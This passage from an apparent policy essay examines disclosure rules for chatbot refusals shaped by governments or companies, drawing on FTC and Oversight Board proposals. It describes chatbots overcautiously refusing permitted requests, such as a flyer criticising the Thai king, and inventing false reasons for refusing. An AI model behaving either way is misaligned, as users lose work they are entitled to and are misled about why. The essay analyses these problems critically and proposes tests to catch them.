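The FTC could reply that it doesn't tell any company to change an answer. A company may steer its chatbot however it likes, as long as it tells people.

This reply doesn't answer the objection, because a company needs the notice only if officials think it has put an ideology ahead of accuracy. Officials would still have to decide which chatbots are slanted. The notice would also require the company to describe itself in terms it may reject. A developer who believes that its model gives a fair account of American history would have to announce that the model distorts history for political ends, or risk a lawsuit. Sayyed thinks the FTC could avoid this by accepting a factual description in the company's own words.

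A rule that applied to every company, whatever its politics, would be easier to defend. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF suggest that the government might lawfully require companies to publish system prompts, or short factual summaries of their models, similar to nutrition labels. A system prompt already exists, so publishing it doesn't make the company profess anything, and officials can check compliance without reading any answers. The groups cite a 2026 study by Anna Neumann and colleagues in which 89% of participants supported some openness about system prompts.

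Users may learn less from such facts than they hope. If a company trained its model not to criticise the Thai king, the system prompt might not mention him. Requiring companies to publish results from political tests would reveal more, but the groups think existing benchmarks are too flawed for the government to require. Officials could also enforce a neutral rule only against companies they dislike. Still, a disclosure rule can avoid making the state a judge of political truth if it applies regardless of the answers' content.

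### The Oversight Board's remedies

The Board worries that companies hide, or don't notice, the influence of governments, whereas the FTC worries that they hide their own political aims from users. The Board can't punish anyone. Meta has to respond to its recommendations, but the other companies can ignore them.

The Board recommends that chatbots show a notice whenever law, company policy, or formal or informal government pressure causes them to refuse or change an answer. The notice should name the restriction and the jurisdiction. OpenAI has made a similar promise to mark omissions made for legal reasons, but the Board's notice would also cover informal pressure, which companies have more reason to keep quiet about. Companies should publish how they respond to government requests at every stage from training to release, along with their policies for handling demands that violate human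 rights law. They should also check their training data, post-training, safety tests and filters for the effects of restrictive speech laws.

These remedies would work for some causes of a refusal and not for others.

| Remedy | Government order | Company guesses what a government wants | Censored training text or a side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to the user | Works if the government permits it | Works if the company admits it | Works only if someone finds the cause |
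| Publishing government requests | Works if the government permits it | Doesn't work | Doesn't work |
| Human rights checks | Can find the pattern | Can find the pattern | Can find the pattern |
| FTC's proposed disclosure | Works if the order makes the company steer | Works if the FTC can prove it | Probably doesn't apply |

The Oversight Board borrows the first two remedies from social media. It advised Meta to tell users when a government request had led to the removal of a post, and Meta began doing so in 2024. Explaining a chatbot's refusal is harder. When Meta removes a post at a government's request, an employee or a program makes a specific decision that the company can record. A refusal that a model learned in post-training may have no such record.

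A company can carry out a human rights check without knowing where a pattern of refusals came from. It can ask for the same flyer about fifty leaders, compare the refusals and retrain the model. This is the most useful remedy for the person in Brisbane because it could get her the flyer, while she would only learn from the others why she can't have it. Its drawback is that the company assesses itself. It could decide that the Thai refusals were sensible caution and publish nothing, so outsiders would still need to run their own tests.

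### Whether disclosed censorship is still censorship

Censorship is still censorship when people are told about it. The Supreme Court struck down the law that held up Corliss Lamont's magazine, even though the Post Office had sent him a card about it. CBS told viewers that it had cut a short, but they still didn't get to see it in the broadcast. If a chatbot tells a Varenian that the law forbids it to discuss a mine's effects on the environment, the government is still keeping her from learning about the arsenic.

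The notice ends the deception, but it could make the obstruction worse. A person who reads that her government bans a subject may be too frightened to ask anyone else about it, the kind of fear that worried the Court in Lamont's case. A good notice would therefore state who the law applies to, so that the user in Brisbane knows Thai law doesn't stop her from writing the flyer.

Disclosure can make a bigger difference when the restriction reflects the company's own opinions, as with Truthly, which advertises its Catholic worldview. Disclosure works only if people see the notice before they choose a chatbot and have alternatives. It doesn't work for government restrictions, because users can't avoid their government's rules by switching products.

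### Whether a model can explain its own refusal

All of these notices require someone to know why the chatbot refused. The model's own explanation is unreliable because the model generates it the same way as any other text and has no record of its training to consult.

How much a chatbot can truthfully tell the user about a refusal depends on where the refusal came from. If a filter blocked the request, the software can name the filter without involving the model. If the system prompt contains a relevant instruction, the model can quote it, unless the operator has told it to keep the prompt secret. The instruction's presence doesn't prove it caused the refusal, since the model might have refused anyway, but the company can check by removing the instruction and repeating the request.

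A refusal that comes from training is the hardest to explain. The model could truthfully reply, "I'm not going to write this flyer, and I can't reliably tell you why. The law where you live may allow you to write it yourself." This is less satisfying than a citation of Thai law, but it doesn't mislead the user, who can still try another chatbot. If the company has found the cause, it can give the model a better explanation to use.

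Companies can also catch false reasons for refusals without knowing the true ones. If a chatbot refuses a request on the grounds that it never criticises named leaders, a tester can ask it to criticise several. If it criticises any of them, the company can train it to stop giving that reason. The FTC's proposal might not require even this, because a made-up reason looks more like a hallucination than deliberate steering. The policy is meant to stop companies from misleading people, but it might not cover the best-documented way in which chatbots mislead people about their refusals.
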